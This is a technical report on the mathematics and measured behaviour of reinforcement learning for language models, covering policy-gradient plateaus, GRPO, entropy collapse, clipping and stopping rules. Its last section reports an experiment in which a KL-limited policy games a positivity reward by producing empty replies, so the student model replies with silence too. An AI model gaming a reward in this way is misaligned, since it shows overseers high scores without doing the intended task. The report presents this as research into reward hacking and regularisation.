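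If each response had its own logit, that factor would make training impractically slow. When the policy spreads its probability evenly over n correct responses and m wrong ones, the squared length of the gap is 1/n + 1/m. With a million of each, raising the success rate from 50% to 90% takes 6.6 million units of time, compared with 6.6 for one of each. In a network, raising the probability of one correct response usually raises that of similar ones too, so the gap can stay long however many responses there are.

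The formula also limits how fast the error can fall. If no response's log probability has a gradient longer than G, the gap is at most 2G long, and 1/(1 − J) grows by at most 4G² per unit of time. The error therefore can't fall faster than about 1/(4G²t), whatever the network. The same limit holds for the average success rate over many prompts, because Suk and Duan prove the identity for that case too.

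This limit is weak in practice. With G = 10, it permits an error as low as 0.0000025 after 1,000 units of time, and G can grow in proportion to the length of the response. The limit applies only to plain policy gradient, and it restricts the error but does not preserve diversity among correct responses. There is no guaranteed upper limit on the error, because the gap can shrink to zero before the model succeeds.

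### A trap that never opens

*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies the simplest form of weight sharing between actions, still in a bandit problem. Each action a has a fixed feature vector φ(a), and its logit is the inner product of φ(a) with a vector of trained weights.

Lin and colleagues show that approximation error doesn't determine whether training succeeds. This error, used in earlier theory, measures how closely a weighted sum of the features can reproduce the rewards. Two of their examples have four actions with rewards 9, 8, 7 and 6 and the feature vectors (0, −2), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (2, 0). They differ only in which of the two middle actions has (0, 1) and which has (−1, 0). The approximation error is about 14 in both, even though the best and worst actions differ by only 3 in reward.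 When the second-best action has (−1, 0), exact policy gradient with a suitable step size reaches the best action from every start. If the two vectors are swapped, training from some starts gets permanently stuck at a reward of 8.

A perfect fit doesn't help either. Another example has rewards of 12, 8 and 4 and features (8, 0), (2, 5) and (2, 1), so the weights 1.5 and 1 reproduce the rewards exactly. Training can still end at action two. Near that corner, the logarithm of π(1)/π(3) changes at the rate (this calculation is original here)

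164 · π(1) − 16 · π(3).

With separate logits, both terms would be positive, and the growing ratio would eventually let the policy leave the plateau. Here, training favours action two over action three by raising the second weight, which also raises the logit of action three but not that of action one. Once action one is less than about a tenth as probable as action three, its probability keeps falling relative to that of action three. This plateau does not end, unlike the long plateaus described earlier, which always ended under exact gradients.

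Lin and colleagues identify two conditions that rule this out. Some weighted sum of the features must rank the actions in the same order as their rewards. The earlier example with logits θ, 2θ and 0 violates this. With three actions, the features must also satisfy

(φ(2) − φ(3)) · (φ(1) − φ(3)) > 0,

so that an update favouring action two over action three also favours action one over action three. In the example above, this product is −4. For more actions, they require

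(φ(i) − φ(j)) · (φ(best) − φ(k)) ≥ 0

whenever action i is better than both j and k, with strict inequality if i is the best action or j = k. Separate logits satisfy all of this.

Under these conditions, and if no two actions have the same reward, exact policy gradient with small steps converges to the best action. The sampled version also converges to it with probability 1, and Lin and colleagues extend this result to any constant step size. For small steps, they also prove a 1/t bound if the average of 1/c² over runs is finite.

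The constants are again very large. For the running three-action example with separate logits, the theorem permits a step size of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At that step size, the bound is uninformative until about 30 trillion steps, even in the best case for c.

Language models probably don't meet the conditions. The number of inequalities grows with the cube of the number of actions, and nothing in pretraining enforces them. Right-or-wrong rewards violate the assumption of distinct rewards, though Lin and colleagues believe their results would hold without it. The network's features also change during training, and Lin and colleagues leave networks and problems with several states to future work. When the general conditions are broken, the convergence theorem no longer rules out a permanent trap, but training may still succeed because the conditions are sufficient and haven't been shown to be necessary.

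### How one prompt's update moves another

The gradient gap also describes interference between prompts. To first order, training on prompt B changes the log-odds of success on prompt A, log(J_A/(1 − J_A)), at a rate equal to J_B(1 − J_B) times the inner product of the two prompts' gaps. Training on B therefore raises the success rate on A if the inner product is positive and lowers it if negative.

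Suk and Duan tested a small version of this, using a bandit with 100 actions and a ten-dimensional context that determined which action was correct. The logits were linear in the context. They trained with exact gradients on contexts where the success rate was between 20% and 80%, and measured success on 500 random contexts. Success improved exponentially fast on some of these contexts and not at all on others. It improved faster on contexts whose gaps aligned with the updates about as well as the training contexts' gaps did.

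Because prompts share parameters in a language model, training on other prompts can move a prompt off a plateau. It can also lower the probability of a prompt's correct responses when that prompt isn't in the batch, which is impossible when every prompt has its own logits.

### Prompts whose responses all score the same

The plateaus in earlier sections occurred near corners, where the policy had little diversity. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows that a diverse policy can get stuck too. If a model spreads its probability over thousands of responses that all earn the same poor reward, the rewards don't indicate which direction would improve it.

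Their theorem bounds the length of the expected gradient for a prompt by

6 · L · B · σ^(2/3).

L is the length of the response in tokens, B measures how strongly the logits change with the weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses. The average reward doesn't appear, so the gradient vanishes whether the responses are all equally bad or all equally good.

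A more direct argument, original to this report, gives the tighter bound √2 · L · B · σ. The gradient is the average product of the reward's deviation from its mean and the gradient of the log probability. The gradient of the log probability has length at most √2 · L · B, and the average size of the deviation is at most σ. With right-or-wrong rewards, the dependence on σ is even stronger, because J(1 − J) equals σ². At a success rate of 1%, σ is about 0.1 and J(1 − J) is about 0.01.

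Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation tasks, using GPT-2 and T5-base, which are both tiny by current standards. In three of the tasks, many prompts had a low reward with almost no variation. Two of these tasks were NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a text, and ToTTo, which asks for a description of a table. The models often continued the input text instead of attempting the task.

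Reward training with PPO had the least effect on prompts with low initial reward deviation. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward deviation and the size of its later reward change was 0.48 under PPO but only 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. On ToTTo, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.16. On IMDB, where most low-deviation prompts already had high rewards, both were 0.72.

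These correlations could reflect poor exploration, since a model that never samples a good answer can't learn from it. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification problems with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They pretrained networks to spread their probability over several labels per example and then rewarded a single label. If pretraining had included that label, the networks learned it easily with reward training. If it hadn't, reward training failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly.

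For linear models with orthonormal inputs and small learning rates, reward training provably needs time of at least order 1/σ² to make the correct label the most probable, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the initial policy. Supervised training needs only order log(1/σ). With two labels worth 1 and −1, 1/σ² is about 1/(4p) when the correct label's initial probability p is small. The two-action solution gives the same escape time for a gap of 2, so both results describe the same plateau.

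On NarrativeQA, PPO with default settings reached a training reward of 0.10, and common remedies did not raise it. Three higher learning rates gave at most 0.05, and higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses each gave at most 0.08. An initial phase of supervised training raised the reward to 0.54. A shorter phase, with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps, gave 96% of the reward reached after a full phase. A few examples were enough to make the model attempt the task, and its responses then earned different rewards.

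More recent methods often avoid these prompts. Suk and Duan describe DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO that filters out prompts whose sampled responses are all correct or all wrong. This saves computation for informative prompts, but it doesn't create a gradient for the hard ones.

### Why Adam doesn't remove the plateau

Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. In a bandit with two actions, one prompt and exact gradients, both logits therefore move by roughly the learning rate at each step, however small the gradient is, and the error shrinks exponentially. The running estimate limits the speed, so with the common decay factor of 0.999, each tenfold reduction in the error eventually takes at least about 4,600 steps. This calculation is original to this report.

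All prompts share the same weights, and Adam rescales their combined gradient. Razin and colleagues point out that a prompt with a tiny gradient therefore still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. Their experiments used Adam and still showed the plateaus. Raising the learning rate doesn't help either, because it amplifies every prompt's contribution equally.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

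GRPO's division by the standard deviation happens within each prompt's own group, so it rescales each prompt separately and partly offsets the vanishing gradient. The two-action model shows by how much. (The calculations in this subsection are original here. They follow the average update with very small steps, and omit clipping and the KL penalty.)

Let the rewards be 1 and 0 and let p be the probability of the correct action. In a very large group, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The log-odds grow at 2p(1 − p) under plain policy gradient, so after the division they grow at 2√(p(1 − p)), which gives

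dp/dt = 2 · (p(1 − p))^(3/2).

From a start at p = 0.5, the solution is

t = (2p − 1) / √(p(1 − p)).

When p is near 1, the right-hand side is about 1/√(1 − p), so the error falls like 1/t². Differentiating the solution recovers the equation above.

Groups are finite, however. If k of the G responses in a group are correct, the group's standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, and the update raises the log-odds by 2η times that amount, so only mixed groups change the policy. Once 1 − p is well below 1/G, almost every mixed group has exactly one wrong response. Such groups make up a fraction of about G(1 − p) of the total and have a standard deviation of √(G − 1)/G. The log-odds therefore grow at the average rate

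2 · √(G − 1) · (1 − p).

This is the late rate of plain policy gradient multiplied by √(G − 1). The error again declines as 1/t and is about 1/(2√(G − 1) · t). The table gives the time from p = 0.5. The values for groups of eight come from numerical integration.

| p | Plain policy gradient | Standardised, groups of 8 | Standardised, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
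| 0.99 | 54 | 22 | 9.8 |
| 0.999 | 506 | 193 | 31.6 |
| 0.9999 | 5,009 | 1,900 | 100 |

With groups of eight, the 1/t² phase hardly exists, because mixed groups are already becoming uncommon at p = 0.9. At p = 0.99, only 8% of groups are mixed. The late speed-up is √7, or about 2.6, and a higher learning rate would achieve the same. Groups of 64 give a factor of about 7.9. (If the implementation divides by G − 1 when it computes the variance, the factor is (G − 1)/√G, or about 2.5 for groups of eight.)

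The equations are symmetric, so the same times apply to leaving a wrong corner. Going from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5 takes 22 units of time with groups of eight and 54 with plain policy gradient. Starting from p = 10⁻⁶, the same two methods take about 190,000 and 500,000 units. With very large groups it would take only 1,000, but each group would need millions of responses to reliably include the correct one.

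Standardising rewards also removes the slowdown that a small reward gap causes under plain policy gradient. If two responses have rewards that differ by Δ, their standard deviation is proportional to Δ, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels Δ. When a reward model scores two equivalent responses slightly differently, and the policy produces only those two, GRPO concentrates on the higher-scoring one as fast as if the other were wrong.

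### How long a step is safe?

Suk and Duan ask how far the weights can move in one step before training goes wrong. Let η be the distance moved, and let μ be the inner product of the step's unit direction with the gradient gap. They prove that the log-odds of success change by ημ, with an error of at most (L₀ + 8G²)η². G again limits the length of the log-probability gradients, and L₀ limits how fast those gradients change. Any step of length up to

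μ / (2(L₀ + 8G²))

in a direction with positive μ therefore raises the success rate.

If μ stays above a positive constant, steps of a fixed safe length make the error shrink exponentially. The 1/t limit still applies to plain policy gradient with a constant learning rate, because each step is proportional to the gradient, which shrinks with J(1 − J). Keeping the step length constant requires an ever larger learning rate, as in the adaptive steps that Liu and colleagues analyse.

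Suk and Duan construct an example in which the steps are too large and the success rate falls to zero, although μ is positive at every step. The example has one correct response and two wrong ones. The updates overshoot back and forth between the wrong responses and also slightly lower the probability of the correct one. Each update moves away from whichever wrong response is more probable, which is enough to make μ positive. At the largest step the theorem allows, the success rate falls from about 33% to 3% in 1,000 steps.

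Suk and Duan chose the update direction in this example by hand. It isn't the policy gradient, which would raise the correct response here, though they present the example as a failure "even with perfect update directions". The example shows that rough agreement with the gradient isn't enough when steps are long, but not that GRPO collapses above a particular learning rate. With two responses, for instance, the two-action calculation above implies that no sampled group lowers the correct one's logit at any learning rate.

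Their analysis of individual tokens adds the response length T and the current success rate. The safe step length becomes roughly proportional to μ(1 − J)/T. They compare this with two algorithms:

- GRPO takes steps proportional to μ√(J(1 − J))/T. These have the right dependence on length, but they shrink too slowly as J approaches 1.
- Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division by length and standard deviation, takes steps proportional to μJ(1 − J). These shrink fast enough near J = 1 but don't adjust for length.

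GRPO's steps grow relative to the safe length like √(J/(1 − J)), where J is the success rate. This factor is 3 when J is 90% and about 10 when J is 99%. Suk and Duan suggest that the resulting overshoot may explain why success rates sometimes stall below 100% at a fixed learning rate.

The abstract says the theory predicts the stall, but the main text more accurately calls this explanation a hypothesis, because the limit on step length is sufficient for progress and exceeding it needn't cause harm. The paper's matching collapse example contains no factor of 1 − J, as the paper acknowledges. The paper does prove that the success rate stays below 100% if the products ημ and the squared step lengths both have finite sums over the run, which could happen if useful directions run out. A run can also appear to stall when it is only slow. In the table above, groups of eight take 3 units of time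 to reach 90% and about 170 to go from 99% to 99.9%.

Suk and Duan trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three mathematics datasets: GSM8K, DeepScaleR and DAPO-17k. In each run, they added up an estimate of ημ over the steps and plotted accuracy against the total. The curves resembled the S-shape that the log-odds formula predicts. However, the estimate of μ includes the factor √(J(1 − J)), where J is the current accuracy, so part of the agreement may come from how μ is estimated. With only one run per dataset, the experiment also can't locate a step-size threshold. A direct test would start several runs from the same highly accurate model and change only the learning rate. If overshooting causes the stall, the runs with smaller steps should reach a higher final accuracy.

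## What do measured training runs show?

When language models train on right-or-wrong rewards without an entropy bonus or KL penalty, their average entropy per token usually falls close to zero within a few hundred steps. The slow 1/t approach described earlier can produce the same curve, so the early fall isn't evidence of a faster mechanism. Low token entropy also doesn't mean that a model gives only one answer.

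### How far entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems. They used GRPO and three related algorithms, with eight responses per prompt and, by default, no KL penalty. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept declining towards zero. On average over 11 runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in entropy came in the first 200 steps and 94% in the first 800. Validation performance improved on almost the same schedule, with 76% of the gain in the first 200 steps and 93% in the first 800.

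*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports absolute entropy values, which these percentages don't show, for GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Entropy started at about 0.25 nats per token, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero. The curve was nearly the same with eight updates per batch of responses as with one, so reusing old samples can't be the only cause of the drop.

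An average entropy of 0.25 nats is already low. If every token were a choice between two options, the more likely one would have a probability of 93%. Practical collapse at δ = 0.01 would begin at 0.056 nats, and 0.01 nats would correspond to a probability of about 99.9%. In this sense, much of the narrowing happens during pretraining, before any reward is given.

### The covariance behind the fall

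To first order, changing each logit by a small amount Δθ(a) changes the entropy by

−Σ π(a) · (log π(a) + H) · Δθ(a).

The average of log π(a) under the policy is −H, so this sum is a covariance:

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δθ(a)).

Exact policy gradient changes each logit by η · π(a) · A(a), where A(a) is the action's advantage, r(a) − J. Cui and colleagues therefore obtain

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), π(a) · A(a)).

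Natural policy gradient removes the factor π(a) in front of the advantage. Entropy falls if the probable actions are also the better ones, and rises if training makes rare actions more likely or a common one less likely.

In the running example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, entropy can fall or rise depending on the starting policy. At the policy (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), one step with η = 0.4 lowers the entropy from 0.833 by about 0.012. At the bad start (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), the same step raises it by about 0.006, because the dominant action is the worst one. Entropy that falls from the first step of training therefore suggests that the pretrained model already tends to favour correct responses.

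*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation and extends the formula to policies with shared weights. Every pair of actions then contributes to the change in entropy, in proportion to the inner product of the gradients of their log probabilities. An update that favours one token can therefore affect the entropy by changing the probability of another.

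Cui and colleagues tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole response as an action. The covariance was large early in training, then settled at a lower but still positive value. It was highest on easy prompts, where the model was most often right. Its curve resembled that of the drop in entropy at each step, but the experiment doesn't show that the two quantities "matched exactly", the wording in the abstract. An exact match would be surprising, because the formula assumes separate logits and the researchers divided log probabilities by response length.

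*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reward training, describes a feedback loop in which reinforcing successes lowers entropy, lower entropy reduces exploration, and training then reinforces an ever narrower set of behaviours. It calls collapse the fixed point of this loop. This may correctly describe the direction of change, but with exact gradients the loop weakens as it proceeds. In the two-action solution with Δ = 1, entropy falls by 0.036 per unit of time at p = 0.9, 0.0009 at p = 0.99 and 0.000014 at p = 0.999.

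### Trading entropy for performance

Cui and colleagues also found that validation performance R follows entropy closely:

R = −a · exp(H) + b.

The coefficients a and b depend on the model and the training data. With these two coefficients, the curve fitted more than 200 measurements in a run. Three algorithms gave the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size.

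They also fitted a and b to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used the curve to predict performance over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. However, the curve takes entropy as its input, so it predicts how well a model will do at a given entropy but not when the model will reach it.

At zero entropy, the formula gives R = b − a, which Cui and colleagues call the ceiling. A softmax policy never reaches zero entropy, but it can get close enough that little performance is left to gain. If a run starts at 0.25 nats, the formula predicts a total gain of 0.284a, and only 3.5% of that gain remains at 0.01 nats. Over so narrow a range, the exponential is also nearly a straight line, with a difference of at most about 3% of the total change. Data from such a run would show that performance rises as entropy falls, but would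 be weak evidence for the exact shape of the relation.

Two quantities that each move in one direction will trace a smooth curve whether or not one drives the other, so a smooth curve between entropy and performance doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain. Testing that requires runs in which the two do not move together. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that the correlation between the two depends heavily on the task.

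The opposite case also occurs. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, prepared the small model Qwen3-4B-Base in two ways before training it with GRPO. One was supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions, and the other was on-policy distillation, in which the larger model scores each token the small model writes. The two groups of models began GRPO with similar accuracy and overlapping entropy.

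The distilled models' entropy fell during training, and after 260 steps they had reached 38.5% to 43.1% accuracy and were still improving. The fine-tuned models stopped improving by step 100 and ended at 33.4% to 36.8%, even though they kept most of their entropy.

The timing of high entropy during training seems to matter more than a model's final entropy. Petrenko and colleagues compared several algorithms and found that total entropy over a run predicted test accuracy better than final entropy did. Runs whose entropy differed only in the last steps performed about equally well. This fits the idea that entropy helps while a model still has something to discover, though the finding is a correlation across training methods.

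The value b − a is therefore best read as a forecast for one training recipe. Cui and colleagues caution that the relation may not be universal, since other groups saw different entropy patterns with other models or with data from another policy. They also report that their interventions improve performance, which would be impossible if b − a were a limit of the model itself.

### Holding entropy up

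The simplest intervention is to sample at a higher temperature. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), this delayed the fall in entropy in earlier experiments but didn't prevent it.

An entropy bonus has given mixed results. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared coefficients of 0.001 and 0.005 in two preliminary runs. The larger coefficient prevented the collapse more effectively and gave better test scores. Cui and colleagues found simple entropy regularisation ineffective, and Xu and colleagues warn that a bonus can drive entropy too high late in training.

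Both Skywork coefficients are tiny by the two-action threshold given earlier, where practical collapse at δ = 0.01 occurs for any τ up to 0.22Δ. Measured against a reward gap of 1, such a bonus would leave almost no probability on wrong responses at the optimum. It can still slow the fall, and it can spread probability among correct responses, whose rewards tie. (The comparison is loose, because language-model training applies the bonus to tokens and rescales the rewards.)

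Changing the clipping limits works more selectively. Petrenko and colleagues prove that if all probabilities stay within the usual 20% limits of PPO and GRPO, a round of updates lowers entropy by at most 20%. This guarantee is weak, since 15 such falls would take entropy from 0.25 to below 0.01. Clipping also doesn't strictly keep every probability within the limits, because it stops the gradient only for sampled tokens.

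DAPO raises the upper limit to 28% and keeps the lower one at 20%, a change known as clip-higher. Petrenko and colleagues report that these values stabilise entropy throughout training. Xu and colleagues show that this happens because the upper limit mostly blocks updates that would raise entropy by promoting rare tokens, while the lower limit mostly blocks updates that would reduce it. Raising the upper limit therefore allows more updates that raise entropy.

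Number formats can have the reverse effect. Common training software rounds log probabilities to the 16-bit bfloat16 format before it computes the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Near a probability of 1%, neighbouring values in that format correspond to probabilities that differ by a factor of about 1.03. Petrenko and colleagues prove that the rounding biases the measured ratio upwards, so rare tokens reach the upper limit too soon and the lower limit too late. Correcting the numerical problems alone brought their model to 79% on the normal test set of AppWorld, a benchmark for software agents, and to 71% on its harder set.

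*UloRL* (2025) excludes a token from the update if it belongs to a correct response and the model already gives it a probability above a high threshold. Entropy fell in the standard runs for all three models tested, but rose when these tokens were excluded.

*UloRL* concludes that overtraining on mastered tokens is a key cause of the fall in entropy, but there is another possible explanation. A token that appears in every response to a prompt receives positive updates from the correct responses and negative updates from the wrong ones, and these largely cancel. Removing only the positive updates leaves the negative ones, which lower the token's probability. This imbalance could have caused the rise in entropy even if mastered tokens had little effect before.

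For each batch, Xu and colleagues estimate how much the entropy-raising and entropy-lowering tokens contribute, then rescale both groups so that the totals cancel. If the lowering updates add up to 3 and the raising updates to 1, the method halves the lowering updates and multiplies the raising ones by 1.5. They report more stable entropy and better results than GRPO on two base models and six mathematics benchmarks.

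Entropy can also have a scheduled floor. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the clipping limits depend on a token's probability and changes them during training. One of its schedules switches to entropy-raising limits whenever entropy falls to 20% of its initial value, and switches back once entropy exceeds an upper threshold that declines over the run. For a model that starts at 0.25 nats, the floor would be 0.05 nats. Even at that floor, if each token is a choice between two options, the model gives one of them about 99% probability.

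### One curve or two phases?

The measured curves appear to have two parts, a sharp drop and a long flat stretch. A single 1/t curve also has this shape on a plot with linear axes, so the shape alone is no reason to apply the 1/t theorems only to the flat stretch.

The averages that Cui and colleagues report allow a rough test, which is original to this report. After 200 steps, 27% of the total fall in entropy remained, and after 800 steps, 6% remained. The table compares these values with the exact two-action solution and with exponential decay. Each curve's time scale is set to match the value at 200 steps, so only the value at 800 steps tests the curve.

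| Curve | Still to come after 200 steps | Still to come after 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Measured average of 11 runs | 27% | 6% |
| Two-action solution from p = 0.5 | 27% | 5.7% |
| Two-action solution from p = 0.93 | 27% | 6.8% |
| Exponential decay | 27% | 0.5% |

A single exponential falls far too fast to match the measured runs, while plain softmax policy gradient with two actions comes close. The same process can therefore produce both the early drop and the slow tail.

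This agreement doesn't establish that the runs follow a 1/t law. It rests on one data point after fitting, and an average of several exponentials with different rates can also have a long tail. The runs also used adaptive optimisers, clipping and standardised rewards, which the two-action solution leaves out. Distinguishing these possibilities would require the entropy of individual runs on a logarithmic scale, over at least ten times as many steps. A plot that shows entropy "near zero" can't distinguish 0.01 from 0.0001, although these values imply very different speeds.

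We can also express the slowdown near a corner in terms of entropy. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Shen that the length of the gradient is at most 2H. For a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, this report gives its own short proof. Let k be the most probable action. The length of the gradient is at most the average distance of the rewards from J, which is at most 2(1 − π(k)), and 1 − π(k) is at most H. Under plain policy gradient, J grows at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so at an entropy of 0.01 it gains at most 0.0004 per unit of time.

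### Many tokens, few answers

Small uncertainties per token add up over a whole response. At 0.005 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has an entropy of about 5 nats, the same as an even choice among about 150 responses. But many of those responses may differ only in wording and lead to the same final answer.

A common output-level measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Petrenko and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward training often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves every problem half the time, so its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If training makes it always right on 80% of the problems and always wrong on the rest, both measures become 80%.

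In *ENVS*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report pass@8 before and after training for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model that operates a desktop computer. They trained it on 86 tasks with ARPO, a variant of GRPO that replays successful attempts, and tested it on those tasks and 214 others.

| Tasks | Before, normal desktop | After, normal desktop | Before, with interruptions | After, with interruptions |
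|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (86) | 73.3% | 81.4% | 66.3% | 62.8% |
| Held out (214) | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| All (300) | 22.7% | 26.7% | 20.3% | 21.7% |

Overall pass@8 rose in both settings, so training doesn't inevitably reduce coverage. Pass@8 fell only on trained tasks with pop-ups and other interruptions, by three tasks out of 86, which could easily be chance.

Pass@k measures whether a model gives at least one correct answer in k attempts, so a model that always gives the same correct answer scores 100%. Counting distinct correct answers is a stricter test, and trained models did poorly on it in the HypoSpace and random-integer experiments described earlier. Both experiments used small models and problems designed to have several equally good answers.

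*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* finds that the more severely a model's entropy collapses, the worse its calibration becomes, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy less well.

### What stops a run

These runs often end after one pass through the training data, rather than at a point set by a convergence theorem. Acikgoz and colleagues trained on about 17,900 problems in batches of 64, which gives 279 steps. Their best GRPO runs were still improving at step 260, the last shared evaluation, so they reached the end of the data before converging.

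Falling validation scores are another reason to stop. The most detailed comparison of stopping rules covers distillation rather than reward training. Acikgoz and colleagues took nine runs that distilled Qwen3-4B-Base from three teachers and evaluated retrospectively how various rules would have performed. One rule stops training when the KL divergence between student and teacher has fallen to 60% of its initial value.

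| Stopping rule | Average step | Accuracy | Points below each run's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, step 40 | 40 | 33.13% | 0.10 |
| KL at 60% of first value | 48.9 | 32.14% | 1.09 |
| Fixed, step 200 | 200 | 30.39% | 2.84 |
| Fixed, step 260 | 260 | 29.75% | 3.48 |

Stopping at step 40 kept nearly all the accuracy with 80% fewer updates than stopping at step 200. The KL rule worked almost perfectly with two of the teachers but lost 3.23 points with the largest one. Looser thresholds of 70% and 80% stopped every run at step 40, so they did as well as the fixed rule. Acikgoz and colleagues chose these rules on the same runs they evaluated, so step 40 is not a recommendation for other models.

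These distillation results apply only partly to reward training. In distillation, KL measures the distance to a teacher and falls during training, while in reward training KL from the starting model usually rises. A student's accuracy can also decline even as it gets closer to its teacher, as happened here. When the reward checks accuracy directly, a flat accuracy curve is more common than a decline, and it may mean only that progress is slow or has stalled below 100%.

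A third option is to limit the KL divergence from the starting policy. Stopping early is equivalent to a KL penalty with β = 1/(ηt) only for exact natural gradient in a bandit, so most runs need an explicit penalty or limit. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) tested how effective a strict limit is.

Cohen and colleagues used PPO to train a policy built on Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral without this training played the student. The policy earned a reward from 0 to 1 for how positive each of the student's replies sounded. A per-token penalty had been hard to tune, because it was either too weak once the policy found a high-reward strategy or so strong that the policy never learned. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a total KL of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

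With 20 nats, the policy settled on saying nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Short turns also left room for more rewards. Most of the KL cost came in the first few turns, since after several empty replies the original model itself expected more of them. With 10 nats, the policy spent most of its budget in the same way but achieved the silence only part of the time. (There were three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because it had learned too little.)

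The size of the KL limit explains why this was possible. Restricting a model to behaviour that it originally shows with probability q produces a KL divergence of log(1/q) nats. A limit of 10 nats allows restriction to behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000, and 20 nats allows 1 in 485 million. At 0.25 nats per token, forcing a model to produce one typical text of 256 tokens would require about 64 nats. A simple repetitive pattern requires far fewer, so a KL limit can rule out most deterministic policies and still permit the most repetitive ones.

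GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than those of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although the average KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL of an episode instead of the average per token.
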